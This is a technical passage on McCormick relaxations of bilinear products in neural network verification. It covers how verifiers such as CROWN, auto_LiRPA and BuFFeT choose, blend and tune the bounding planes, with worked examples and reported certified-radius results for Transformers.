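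Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth, in *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions*, credit McCormick with the four inequalities and Al-Khayyal and Falk, in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (1983), with the proof that these describe the convex hull. Linderoth instead credits the upper half of the result to Al-Khayyal's later overview, *Jointly constrained bilinear programs and related problems* (1990). The two halves are mathematically equivalent because replacing y by −y turns the surface upside down, so the upper planes for xy are the lower planes for x(−y) with their signs reversed.

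Anstreicher, Burer and Park (2020), in *Convex Hull Representations for Bounded Products of Variables*, call these inequalities RLT constraints, after the reformulation-linearization technique, a more general method that also multiplies known inequalities together. The planes remain standard in optimization. Wilhelm and Stuber (2023), in *Improved convex and concave relaxations of composite bilinear forms*, list BARON, ANTIGONE, CPLEX and Gurobi among the solvers that use them. Gutekunst, Nurkanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids*, apply them to products of voltages in a small power grid, but add a stronger curved lower bound for squares.

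### Zero-width and unbounded intervals

If the lower and upper bounds of x both equal k, then x is constant and all four planes equal ky. A constant initial cell state in an LSTM is a typical case. The general formulas still work because they contain no division, but it is better to write ky directly. Otherwise, L1 includes the term y_L(x − k). This term is zero in the network, but back-substitution would replace x with a linear bound that may differ from k, adding avoidable error.

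Each plane uses one end of each interval, and its derivation needs only those two ends to be finite, so an infinite end removes only the planes that use it. If x lies in [1, ∞) and y in [−1, 2], then L1 = −x + y + 1 and U1 = 2x + y − 2 are still sound, but L2 and U2 are lost because they use the upper end of x. If both factors are bounded below and unbounded above, only L1 remains, and no other upper plane can replace U1 or U2 because xy eventually exceeds any plane.

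If x can be any real number and y ranges over an interval of positive width, no sound plane exists on either side. For a lower plane with slope a in x to be sound, (y − a)x must stay bounded below as x goes to plus and minus infinity. This requires y = a, which can't hold for every y in the interval.

Code has to detect these cases explicitly. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity produces "not a number", which can spread through later steps. Liu and colleagues require finite, valid bounds before applying the McCormick step. In the optimization solver SCIP, a routine for linear bounds on products returns a failure flag when the numbers are too large.

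### Factors of known sign

The four formulas hold for every combination of signs. Signs matter in the next step, when back-substitution replaces x and y with their own linear bounds. In L1, the coefficient of x is y_L, so the sign of y_L decides which linear bound replaces x. Wilhelm and Stuber state the same rule for curved bounds as choosing the substitution that gives the smaller result.

In the running example x is always positive, so y has a positive coefficient in all four planes, either 1 or 3. The lower planes therefore use the lower linear bound on y, and the upper planes use the upper one. The coefficient of x is −1 in L1 and 2 in L2, so L1 uses the upper linear bound on x and L2 uses the lower one.

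If both factors are nonnegative, so are the coefficients. A lower bound on the product then needs only lower linear bounds on the factors, although L2 still uses the constants x_U and y_U. When x_L = 0, as for a gate that can close completely, L1 and U1 simplify to y_L x and y_U x.

### Rounding error

The coefficients of each plane are ends of the box, so a program can copy them without error. Only the constant requires a multiplication, and rounding it the wrong way can lift a lower plane slightly above the surface. The program should round the product of the two ends upward for L1 and L2, and downward for U1 and U2, before subtracting it. The ends of the box must also come from calculations that round outward.

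Rounding error is largest relative to the gap between the planes and the product when the box is narrow and far from zero. Suppose both factors are near 1,000 and each ranges over an interval of width 0.1. The largest gap is then 0.0025. In single precision, which many programs use on graphics cards, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding a plane's constant term can introduce an error of up to 0.03, more than ten times the largest gap.

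Rounding the constants correctly protects only this step, because every later multiplication in back-substitution rounds as well.

### Tighter bounds from extra information

The envelope is the best convex region if we know only the box containing the factors, but more information can shrink it. For instance, if both factors lie in [0, 1] and x ≥ y, the possible pairs fill only a triangle. Linderoth shows that the best convex lower bound on this triangle is y²/(1 + y − x), except at the corner (1, 0), where it is 0. At x = 0.75, y = 0.25, this bound is 0.125, while both lower planes give 0 and the true product is 0.1875. The four-corner test has no direct equivalent here, because xy is curved along the slanted edge.

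A verifier often has another kind of extra information, a linear lower bound on x in terms of the network's input. Call this bound u, and let a be the largest value it takes over the input region. Wilhelm and Stuber restate an inequality by He and Tawarmalani that uses both:

xy ≥ w_y u + y_L x + a y − a y_U.

Its gap is (x − u)(y − y_L) + (a − u)(y_U − y), which is non-negative because u is never above x or a. Setting u = a = x_L gives L1, and setting u = x and a = x_U gives L2, so both lower planes are special cases of the inequality.

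For example, let x = 1 + 2s² for an input s in [0, 1], and keep y in [−1, 2]. The tangent at s = 0.5 gives u = 0.5 + 2s, with a = 2.5, and the inequality becomes xy ≥ 3u − x + 2.5y − 5. At s = 0.75 and y = 0.5, the product is about 1.06. L1 gives −0.63, L2 gives −0.25 and the new bound gives 0.13. At s = 0.5 and the same y, L1 gives 0 and the new bound gives only −0.75, so the new bound supplements the planes but doesn't replace them.

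Known bounds on the product can help even more. An attention weight, for example, never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic can give a larger upper bound. With two scores in [−1, 1], each exponential lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the reciprocal of their sum lies in [0.18, 1.36], so the upper bound on the product is 3.69.

Suppose both factors are non-negative and their product is at most u, where u is now a constant. Then, for any p > 0,

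xy ≤ √(u · xy) ≤ (px + uy/p)/2.

The first step uses xy ≤ u. The second step holds because the square root of a product of two non-negative numbers is at most their average. The right side is a plane, so back-substitution can use it. When both scores are 0, the attention weight is 0.5 and both upper McCormick planes give 1.04, while the new plane with p = 0.71 gives 0.71. The new plane can fail the four-corner test because some corners of the box violate the limit on the product, and no input reaches those corners.

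The hull depends on the middle expression in this chain. Anstreicher and colleagues prove that when both factors lie in [0, 1] and u is below 1, the four planes, the limit z ≤ u and the curved constraint z² ≤ u · xy describe the convex hull exactly. The planes above are tangent to the curved surface z² = u · xy.

A lower limit on the product also tightens the upper side of the hull. If xy is at least 0.2 on the unit square, both factors must be at least 0.2, and the upper planes for this smaller box give 0.4 at x = y = 0.5. The exact hull gives an upper bound of 0.28 there, and the true product is 0.25. If the product has both a lower and an upper limit, describing the hull takes up to three curved constraints, each for a different part of the box.

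These results assume non-negative factors. For factors that can change sign, Anstreicher and colleagues suggest splitting the box at zero and treating each part separately. In the running example, this gives one box with y in [−1, 0] and another with y in [0, 2].

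## Choosing one lower and one upper plane

A linear-programming solver can use all four planes of the envelope at once, as inequality constraints on x, y and a new variable z that represents the product. lumix, a Python library for writing optimization problems, builds these four constraints for each product.

Back-substitution carries a single linear expression, so it needs one linear function in place of each product, but the maximum of L1 and L2 is not linear. Keeping a separate expression for each plane would double the number of expressions at every product, giving 2^k after k products, and the small LSTM described earlier has 640 products.

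The solver avoids this doubling, but it has to solve large problems. One layer of the Transformers described earlier contains 524,288 multiplications, and the envelopes for these multiplications need about 2.1 million inequalities. The verifier would also have to solve a new problem for each end of each intermediate interval.

### The cost of keeping one plane

The volume between the lower and upper bounds measures how much accuracy is lost. The average gap between the product and each side of the envelope is w_x w_y/12, so the envelope's average thickness is w_x w_y/6. Multiplying by the area of the box, w_x w_y, gives a volume of (w_x w_y)²/6, which is 6 in the running example.

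The gap of L1 is (x − x_L)(y − y_L). Over the box, x − x_L averages w_x/2 and y − y_L averages w_y/2. The two vary independently, so the gap averages w_x w_y/4. The other three planes have the same average gap. Either lower plane paired with either upper plane therefore encloses a volume of (w_x w_y)²/2, or 18 in the example, which is three times the volume of the envelope.

The largest gap grows even more, by a factor of four, from 1.5 to 6 in the example.

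### The first verifier for Transformers

Ko and colleagues used gradient descent to find planes for the products in recurrent networks. This search was too slow for attention, which has far more products. In 2020, Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for Transformers and replaced the search with a fixed formula, L1 below and U1 above, for every product.

They justified this choice by proving that it minimizes the volume between the two planes. A shorter proof uses the fact that a plane's average height over the box equals its height at the centre. The volume is therefore smallest when the lower plane is as high as possible at the centre and the upper plane is as low as possible there.

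The centre is halfway between the corners (x_L, y_U) and (x_U, y_L). A sound lower plane is at most x_L y_U at one of these corners and at most x_U y_L at the other, so its height at the centre is at most

(x_L y_U + x_U y_L)/2.

In the example, this is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, and L1 reaches it. The other two corners give the matching limit for an upper plane, (−1 + 6)/2 = 2.5, which U1 reaches. The smallest possible volume is therefore 6 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 18.

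The other difficulty was the amount of computation. In an attention layer, every output position depends on every input position. With n positions and m sublayers, pure back-substitution needs a number of coefficient matrices proportional to m²n². Shi and colleagues reduced this to m²n by going through the attention layers in the forward direction:

1. For each entry of a query, key or value, keep a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the embeddings of the changed words. An embedding is the vector that represents a word.
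2. Bound each product of a query entry and a key entry by L1 and U1. Replace the factors with their own linear bounds according to the signs of the coefficients, and add up the results to bound the attention score.
3. Bound the exponentials, their sum and its reciprocal with straight lines, then use L1 and U1 again for the product that gives the attention weight.
4. Bound the products of attention weights and values in the same way and add them up.

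Back-substitution from a later layer stops at the nearest attention layer and inserts these bounds, which are already written in terms of the input.

A forward pass is less accurate because it bounds each quantity without accounting for how later layers will combine them. In the small classifier, back-substitution added −3.5h₁ and 2h₁ before choosing a line for h₁. A forward pass would bound t₁ and t₂ separately, using the upper line of h₁ in one and the lower line in the other.

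An experiment on smaller Transformers trained on Yelp reviews measured this effect by comparing certified radii. A certified radius is the largest change to one word's embedding for which the method can prove that the classification stays the same. In Euclidean length, the average radius was 0.599 for a purely forward method (12 seconds), 0.947 for pure back-substitution (140 seconds) and 0.946 for the combination (26 seconds).

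The main experiments used full-sized models and compared the method with interval arithmetic on the Yelp and SST review datasets. Each radius below is an average over ten sentences. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the classification, so no sound method can certify a larger radius.

| Data and number of layers | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the result |
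|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval arithmetic is useless here, and it gets about a thousand times worse with each added layer. The linear bounds also weaken with depth, from 48% of the last column to 7% on Yelp and from 69% to 29% on SST. These results are strong evidence for linear bounds in general, but they provide little evidence for choosing L1 and U1, because the experiments didn't include the other planes.

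### Why volume cannot choose

L2 has the same height at the centre as L1, so it encloses the same volume. So does any blend αL1 + (1 − α)L2 with α between 0 and 1. A blend is sound because it is a weighted average of two functions that both lie below xy.

By the centre argument, a sound lower plane reaches the maximum height at the centre only if it equals xy at both (x_L, y_U) and (x_U, y_L). The planes that do so form a family with one free parameter, and the sound ones are exactly the blends of L1 and L2. Likewise, the sound upper planes with the minimum height at the centre are exactly the blends of U1 and U2.

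Shi and colleagues derived L1 for the case where the plane touches the surface along the edge x = x_L, and L2 for the case where it touches along x = x_U. They noticed that the two give equal volumes and chose L1. Their case analysis does not cover the blends, which touch the surface only at two corners.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains the full tie. The average gap is a linear function of the plane, so blending two planes with the same average gap gives a third plane with that gap.

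For the ReLU, the lower line αs leaves an area of αl²/2 on the negative side and (1 − α)u²/2 on the positive side. The total is smallest at α = 1 if u > |l| and at α = 0 if u < |l|. Every α gives the same total only when u = |l|, whereas for products the tie holds on every box.

The fixed choice depends on notation. Swapping the names of x and y leaves L1 unchanged but turns U1 into U2. A verifier that computes the attention score as key times query therefore uses different upper planes than one that computes it as query times key, although the network is the same.

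### What decides the bound

The best plane depends on what the network does with the product. The table gives lower bounds over the running box on xy alone, xy − 4y, and f = xy − x/2 − 2y. The middle blend, with α = 1/2, is 0.5x + 2y − 2.5 on this box.

| Lower bound used for xy | Average gap | Largest gap | xy | xy − 4y | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 6 | −3 | −8 | −5.5 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 6 | −7 | −6 | −5.5 |
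| Middle blend | 1.5 | 3 | −4 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Both planes, with a solver | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | −6 | −2.5 |
| True minimum | – | – | −3 | −6 | −2.5 |

L1, L2 and their middle blend all have the same average gap. L1 and L2 are each the worst or joint worst choice for at least one of the functions, but the middle blend never is. For xy alone, L1 gives the exact minimum, while L2 gives a bound that is 4 too low. For xy − 4y, L2 gives the exact minimum and L1's bound is 2 too low. For f, L1 and L2 each give −5.5, so neither can prove f > −3, but the middle blend gives the exact minimum.

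The result for f is a special case because the terms −x/2 and −2y cancel the slopes of the middle blend, leaving the constant −2.5. Other functions need other mixing weights.

A proof depends on the gap at the input where the bound is lowest, and that input can move when the plane changes. Huang and colleagues argue that the deciding gap is the one at the worst-case input, where the true margin is smallest, and not the average gap. This is only partly right, because a large gap at that input can ruin a proof but a small one doesn't guarantee success. For example, f reaches its minimum at (1, 2) and (3, −1), where L1 and L2 are both exact. The bound from L1 still falls to −5.5 at (3, 2), where f is 0.5 and the gap is 6.

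### Rules for a fixed choice

**Trying both planes** is the easiest method to implement. The verifier runs back-substitution once with each plane and keeps the larger lower bound, which is sound because both bounds are sound. For the product alone, this gives −3. With k products there are 2^k combinations, so a practical version makes the same choice for every product. Two lower planes and two upper planes then give four passes. The best pair can differ between outputs, so the verifier should compare the passes separately for each output.

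This method has a clear limit. For f, both planes give −5.5, and keeping the better one gains nothing.

**Choosing by the coefficients** needs fewer passes. Suppose back-substitution has reached a product, and dividing the current expression by the product's coefficient gives

F = xy + px + qy

plus terms that don't involve x or y. L1 makes F too low by w_x w_y at (x_U, y_U) and is exact at the other three corners. L2 makes it too low by the same amount at (x_L, y_L). The error does the least harm where F is large, so the rule is to use L1 if F(x_U, y_U) ≥ F(x_L, y_L) and L2 otherwise. With m_x and m_y for the midpoints of the two intervals, the condition for L1 becomes

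w_x(m_y + p) + w_y(m_x + q) ≥ 0.

In the running example, the left side is 7 for the product alone, so the rule gives L1. For xy − 4y it is −5, so the rule gives L2. For f it is 0, which matches the tie at −5.5.

If the product's coefficient is negative, a lower bound on the output needs an upper plane. U1 misses the corner (x_U, y_L) and U2 misses (x_L, y_U), so U1 is the better choice if F(x_U, y_L) ≤ F(x_L, y_U). This is the same as

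w_x(m_y + p) ≤ w_y(m_x + q).

The rule always gives the better of the two planes for a single product whose factors can take any pair of values in the box. In a network, it may give the worse one, for two reasons.

One problem is that p and q may be incomplete. The back-substitution algorithm that Li and colleagues describe processes a product only after every operation that uses it has passed back a coefficient. The product's own coefficient is therefore final, but its factors may also feed operations that the algorithm has not yet processed, and these can still change p and q. A verifier can instead run one pass with any planes, record the coefficients, use them to choose new planes and run a second pass. The new planes change the coefficients again, so the second pass may not be better, and the verifier should keep the better of the two results.

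The other reason is that the network may never reach some parts of the box. Suppose interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for y, but y is never below 1.5. The rule still picks L1 for the product alone. If back-substitution then recovers the true range of y, L1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, while L2 gives 0.5, which is closer to the true minimum of 1.5.

**Starting from the middle blend** needs no information about later layers. On the lower side, the plane is

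m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y − r_x r_y,

and on the upper side the last sign changes to plus. This is the tangent plane at the centre of the box, moved down or up by the product of the radii.

A good reason to prefer the middle blend is that its largest gap is as small as possible. A blend with weight α has a gap of αw_x w_y at (x_U, y_U) and (1 − α)w_x w_y at (x_L, y_L). The larger of these is smallest at α = 1/2, where both are w_x w_y/2. No sound lower plane does better, because its gaps at these two corners must add up to at least w_x w_y. On a box whose points are all reachable, the middle blend therefore loses at most w_x w_y/2, while L1 or L2 can lose twice as much. The middle blend can still give a worse bound than L1 or L2 does. For the product alone, it gives −4 and L1 gives −3.

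The two middle blends are also the only parallel pair with minimum volume. Parallel planes suit methods that store each quantity as one linear function plus an error term. The Python library boundlab bounds products this way, adding a new error term whose size is the product of the radii. Vertovec and colleagues likewise gave both planes equal weight in all their experiments on barrier functions.

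The middle blend seems the safest choice for a verifier that must fix its planes in advance. If there is time for a second pass, the coefficient rule can improve on the blend for products where one plane is clearly better. A verifier can also tune the mixing weights by gradient descent, which takes longer.

Huang and colleagues compared the fixed choice of L1 and U1 with tuned blends. On three-layer Transformers for Yelp reviews, the fixed choice gave an average certified radius of 0.130, about 8% below the 0.142 reached with tuning, and tuning gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases. On one-layer Transformers for SST, tuning raised the radius only from 0.466 to 0.468. Checking one radius on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with tuning and up to 21 seconds without.

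### How a bad choice shows itself

The clearest sign of a poor choice of planes is a bound looser than the one from interval arithmetic. In the running example, L2 and U2 put the product in [−7, 8], while interval arithmetic gives [−3, 6]. A verifier that computes both should keep the tighter bound at each end. This tightens the product's interval, but back-substitution from later layers will still use the poorly chosen planes.

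Another sign is that the final bound changes a lot when the planes change. The true minimum doesn't depend on the planes, so if L1 gives a lower bound of −3 and L2 gives −7, the bound from L2 is at least 4 too low.

One can see which product is responsible by running the network on the input where the final linear bound is lowest. This gives the values of x and y, and the gap formulas then give the error of each plane at that point. A gap close to w_x w_y means the point is near the one corner where the plane is not exact, and the other plane is almost exact there.

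Switching planes then helps only if the bound does not become just as low somewhere else. Switching does not help for f, because L1 has its lowest point at (3, 2) and L2 has its lowest point at (1, −1), both with a gap of 6. When the two planes fail at opposite corners like this, the verifier needs a blend of them or a smaller box.

### What current tools do

LeCates and Wu describe auto_LiRPA as the most widely used implementation of linear bound propagation with tunable bounds. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, are built on it, so its defaults affect many results. LeCates and Wu's own tool, Luna, does not yet support products of two variables.

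The auto_LiRPA documentation page *Bound Options* lists five choices for the lower line of an unstable ReLU and identifies the default. It lists no such setting for products and does not specify which planes a plain pass uses. The tutorial by Li and colleagues pairs L1 with U2, but only as an example of a valid choice. On the box from the running example, that pair bounds the product within [−3, 8], while L1 and U1 give [−3, 6].

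A short test settles the question for any installed version. Ask the tool for its linear bounds on xy over the running box and read off the coefficients of x and y:

| Plane | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | −1 | 1 |
| L2 | 2 | 3 |
| U1 | 2 | 1 |
| U2 | −1 | 3 |
| Middle blend, either side | 0.5 | 2 |

Other values indicate either a blend with a different weight or a different kind of bound. Repeating the test with the factors swapped can show whether a fixed choice depends on their order.

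In their 2024 work on branch and bound, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the planes from 2020 are optimal only for the product, not for the final bound. They added tunable mixing weights for products to α,β-CROWN.

The starting planes can still matter when tuning is enabled. By default, auto_LiRPA initializes its tunable parameters from one plain pass and then improves only the bounds of the last layer. The intermediate intervals don't change, so a poor fixed choice in an early layer can leave every later product with a wider box than necessary.

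## Optimizing the blend of planes for the final bound

The blends αL1 + (1 − α)L2 and αU1 + (1 − α)U2 replace the choice between two planes with the choice of a mixing weight α. The lower and upper bounds on each product have separate weights, and a verifier can adjust all of them by gradient ascent on the final bound.

### The formula

The coefficients are easy to compute. Shi and colleagues give them for GenBaB, a branch-and-bound framework presented at the TACAS conference in 2025. Write each plane as ax + by + c:

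| Side | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | αy_L + (1 − α)y_U | αx_L + (1 − α)x_U | −αx_L y_L − (1 − α)x_U y_U |
| Upper | αy_U + (1 − α)y_L | αx_L + (1 − α)x_U | −αx_L y_U − (1 − α)x_U y_L |

On the running box, the lower blend is (2 − 3α)x + (3 − 2α)y + 7α − 6. Every lower blend is exact at the corners (1, 2) and (3, −1), so changing α rotates the plane about the line through those two points. Raising α lifts the plane at (1, −1) and lowers it at (3, 2).

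The table gives the lower bounds that different weights produce for xy, xy − 4y and f = xy − x/2 − 2y.

| α | xy | xy − 4y | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (L2) | −7 | −6 | −5.5 |
| 1/4 | −5.5 | −6 | −4 |
| 1/2 | −4 | −6 | −2.5 |
| 3/4 | −3 | −6.5 | −4 |
| 1 (L1) | −3 | −8 | −5.5 |
| Best weights | 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/2 only |

Each function's bound equals its true minimum at the best weights for that function. The best weight is not always 0, 1/2 or 1. For xy + x/4 − 3y/2, only α = 3/4 gives the true minimum of −0.75, while the middle blend (α = 1/2) gives −2.25.

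No single weight is best for all three functions in the table, so a verifier that bounds several outputs should tune a separate set of weights for each. Kern and colleagues instead tune one set to optimize the sum of all the bounds. This takes fewer passes, but tightening the bound on one output can loosen the bound on another.

### The gradient procedure

The method comes from work on ReLU networks, where the adjustable number is the slope of the lower line. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, credit Xu and colleagues with tuning these slopes by gradient ascent. The plain back-substitution method is called CROWN, and the tuned version is α-CROWN. For products, the procedure is:

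1. **Initialize.** Run a plain pass to find the box of each product, and give every α a starting value such as 1/2.
2. **Propagate.** Build the blended planes, back-substitute to the input and minimize the resulting linear function over the input region. The minimum is the current bound B.
3. **Check.** If B proves the property, stop.
4. **Differentiate.** Compute the derivative of B with respect to every α. Automatic differentiation does this in one further pass.
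5. **Update.** Add the derivative times a step size η to each α.
6. **Clip.** Replace any α below 0 with 0 and any α above 1 with 1.
7. **Repeat** from step 2, keeping the largest B found so far, until the time or the number of steps runs out.

When x and y are linear functions of the network's input and the product has a positive coefficient k in the expression to be bounded, the derivative is k(L1 − L2), evaluated at the input where the final linear bound is lowest. The update therefore moves weight towards whichever lower plane is higher at that input. The weight on the upper planes doesn't affect this bound, so its derivative is zero. If k is negative, the bound uses the upper planes instead, and the derivative with respect to their weight is k(U1 − U2).

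The function f shows the procedure at work. Putting the blend in place of xy gives

f ≥ (1.5 − 3α)x + (1 − 2α)y + 7α − 6.

When α < 1/2, both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at (1, −1) and equals 6α − 5.5. When α > 1/2, both are negative, so the minimum is at (3, 2) and equals 0.5 − 6α. At α = 1/2, both coefficients are zero and only the constant −2.5 remains, which is the true minimum of f.

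Suppose the search starts from L1 and has to prove f > −3:

| Step | α | Bound on f | Lowest point | Derivative | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5.5 | (3, 2) | −6 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −3.7 | (3, 2) | −6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −3.1 | (1, −1) | 6 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −2.8 | – | – | – |

The proof succeeds at step 3. If η had stayed at 0.05, α would have gone back to 0.7 and then alternated between 0.7 and 0.4 without proving the property. The bound has a sharp peak at 1/2, and its derivative does not shrink near the peak, so the step size must shrink for α to settle there. Because α can alternate in this way, step 7 keeps the best bound found so far rather than the most recent one.

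### Why every step is sound

Any α in [0, 1] gives a sound plane, so the search returns a sound bound whenever it stops. A wrong derivative or a bad step size can make the bound looser but not unsound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the tuned bound of α-CROWN as the maximum over α of valid lower bounds, which is also a valid lower bound.

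An implementation needs clipping to keep the weights in this range. At α = 1.1, the supposed lower bound at the corner (1, −1) of the running box is −0.4, which is above the product, −1.

Instead of clipping α, one can write α = σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid, and tune θ over all real numbers. Kern and colleagues do this for the slopes of activation functions with one input. On six image classifiers with 100 test images each, their method proved 360 properties with the sigmoid and 346 when it tuned the slopes directly. The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1 exactly, so a search meant to start at L1 or L2 has to start with α slightly above 0 or slightly below 1.

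### The cost of tuning

Each optimization step repeats the whole back-substitution. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states that T steps require T full backward passes. LeCates and Wu describe a version that starts from the plain method's choices, takes a fixed number of steps and then runs a final pass with the tuned values.

In comparisons by Kern and colleagues on a six-layer tanh network, α-CROWN proved 10 of 100 properties without tuning. With 20 gradient steps for each lower and upper output bound, it proved 20, but the total time rose from 18.5 seconds to 3,579 seconds. This network contains no products, so tuning blended planes may not give a similar gain.

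### Why one weight per side is enough

Optimizing over blends instead of all planes reduces three coefficients to one free parameter. This doesn't loosen the bound, because for every sound lower plane, some blend is at least as high on the whole box.

The proof uses the minimax theorem. Take the worst point of the box for each α, and then the best α:

max over α of min over (x, y) of [αL1 + (1 − α)L2 − P].

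If this value is at least zero, the best α gives the blend we need.

1. The expression in brackets is linear in α when (x, y) is fixed and linear in (x, y) when α is fixed. The interval [0, 1] and the box are both convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem says that the maximum and the minimum can change places without changing the value.
2. After the exchange, α can depend on the point, so the best choice is to put all the weight on the higher plane. The value becomes the minimum over the box of max(L1, L2) − P.
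3. The function max(L1, L2) is the lower surface of the McCormick envelope. The region on or above P is convex and contains the product's graph, so it also contains the envelope, which is the convex hull of that graph. P is therefore never above max(L1, L2), and the value is at least zero.

The corners show which weights work. Let e_L be the gap of P at (x_L, y_L) and e_U its gap at (x_U, y_U). The blend's gaps there are (1 − α)w_x w_y and αw_x w_y, and the blend is exact at the other two corners. It is therefore at least as high as P everywhere if and only if

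1 − e_L/(w_x w_y) ≤ α ≤ e_U/(w_x w_y).

For example, interval arithmetic on the running box gives the constant lower bound −3, a horizontal plane. Its gaps are 2 at (1, −1) and 9 at (3, 2), so every α from 2/3 to 1 gives a blend that is at least −3 everywhere on the box. At α = 2/3 the blend is (5y − 4)/3, which equals −3 along the edge y = −1 and is higher everywhere else. The best blend is never worse than interval arithmetic, although a single fixed plane can be, as L2 is here.

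Replacing y with −y turns the upper planes into lower ones, so the result holds for both upper and lower planes. Replacing P with the higher blend can't lower the final bound, as long as the rest of the back-substitution keeps x and y inside their box.

Kern and colleagues prove a related result for activation functions with one input. An upper line steeper than every part of the function's upper convex hull is worse than some line with the hull's steepest slope. Allowing a wider range of slopes reduced the number of properties proved after tuning from 86 to 79 for one activation function and from 32 to 25 for another. Blends of McCormick planes avoid this problem because their slopes are always within the useful range.

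The number of weights is still large. With one weight per side, the Transformers described earlier need about a million per layer.

### The best weights and linear programming

If all the intermediate intervals are fixed, a linear-programming solver can use all four planes of every product as constraints, and its optimum is a natural target for the tuned bound.

By linear-programming duality, there is a non-negative multiplier for each constraint such that the constraints, multiplied and added together, prove the solver's bound. Let z stand for the product, and let λ1 and λ2 be the multipliers of z ≥ L1 and z ≥ L2. Adding these two constraints gives

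(λ1 + λ2)z ≥ λ1L1 + λ2L2,

which is λ1 + λ2 times the single constraint z ≥ αL1 + (1 − α)L2, with

α = λ1/(λ1 + λ2).

A problem that contains only this blend therefore has at least as high a bound as the problem with both planes. The bound can't be higher, because the two planes imply the blend. The same holds for the upper planes. If both multipliers are zero, any α gives the same bound.

Under the mild conditions mentioned earlier, back-substitution gives the same bound as a solver with one lower and one upper plane per product. With the best weights, it therefore matches the bound of the solver with all four planes. For f, both multipliers are 1/2, so α = 1/2.

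*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes plain CROWN as a greedy algorithm for the linear program. Tuning improves on the greedy choice, although a limited number of gradient steps may not reach the optimum. Tuning is faster than a solver because back-substitution runs well on graphics cards, whereas Wang and colleagues note that linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelize on them.

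### When the weights also change the intervals

Optimizing the weights can beat the solver's bound only if the intervals can change. The weights of an early product affect the intervals of everything computed from it, and narrower intervals give later products tighter planes.

Suppose a gate v in [0, 1] multiplies f. The true minimum of vf is −2.5. A plain pass with L1 and U1 puts f in [−5.5, 3.5], so the lower planes for vf are

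−5.5v and f + 3.5v − 3.5.

No choice of weights gives a better bound than −3.67 with these planes, and neither does a solver that uses all of them. The lowest point is at f = −2.5 and v = 2/3, where both planes equal −3.67.

Suppose the verifier first tunes the weights for the interval of f. With α = 1/2 on both sides, f lies in [−2.5, 0.5]. The first plane for vf becomes −2.5v, which gives the exact minimum of −2.5. The verifier can then prove vf > −3, which it could not do with the fixed interval.

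Wang and colleagues report the same effect in ReLU networks. Linear-programming verifiers have to fix the intermediate bounds in advance. Tuning those bounds together with the final one generally gives better results than a typical solver does. auto_LiRPA tunes only the last layer's bounds by default, so it does not get this benefit.

Tuning the intervals makes each step slower, because the verifier has to recompute the later boxes and rebuild their planes. The problem is also no longer a linear program, because the weights now multiply interval ends that depend on other weights. Gradient ascent can then stop at a local optimum that is not global, so the starting point matters more. The bounds remain sound because each box comes from sound planes.

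### BuFFeT: the maximum of two planes as a ReLU

GenBaB's experiments mainly test splitting and do not isolate the effect of the weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tests that effect more directly. Its method, BuFFeT, changes the planes for attention products in the 2020 Transformer verifier, and the paper compares it with the original verifier, which uses L1 and U1.

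BuFFeT starts from the higher of the two lower planes and the lower of the two upper planes and rewrites both with a ReLU:

- max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1)
- min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2)

These expressions are exact but not linear, so each ReLU needs a linear bound. Both sides need only a lower line for the ReLU, because the upper side subtracts it. With a line of slope m between 0 and 1, the lower side becomes

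L1 + m(L2 − L1) = (1 − m)L1 + mL2.

This is the blend with α = 1 − m, so BuFFeT and GenBaB search the same family of planes. A slope of 0 gives L1 and U1, and a slope of 1 gives L2 and U2. The ReLU form is useful because any method for choosing ReLU slopes can also choose planes, and Liu and colleagues try two such methods.

**r-BuFFeT** uses a fixed rule for the slope. If the ReLU's input lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the slope is 0 when |l| > |u| and 1 when |u| > |l|. This is the area-minimizing choice described earlier for an ordinary ReLU.

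o-BuFFeT tunes the slopes with the Adam optimizer. It minimizes log(1 + e^(−B)), where B is the lower bound on the classifier's margin. This is equivalent to maximizing B, and the search stops as soon as B is positive. The slopes also affect the intervals of later operations, so the bound can be tighter than that of a linear program with fixed intervals.

### The rule needs more than the box

On a plain box, the rule has nothing to choose between. The ReLU's input on the lower side is

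L2 − L1 = w_y x + w_x y − x_U y_U + x_L y_L.

Over the box, L2 − L1 has its maximum, w_x w_y, at (x_U, y_U) and its minimum, −w_x w_y, at (x_L, y_L). The maximum and minimum are equal in size on every box, as they are for U1 − U2, which is another form of the tie in volume. In the running example, L2 − L1 = 3x + 2y − 7 ranges from −6 to 6.

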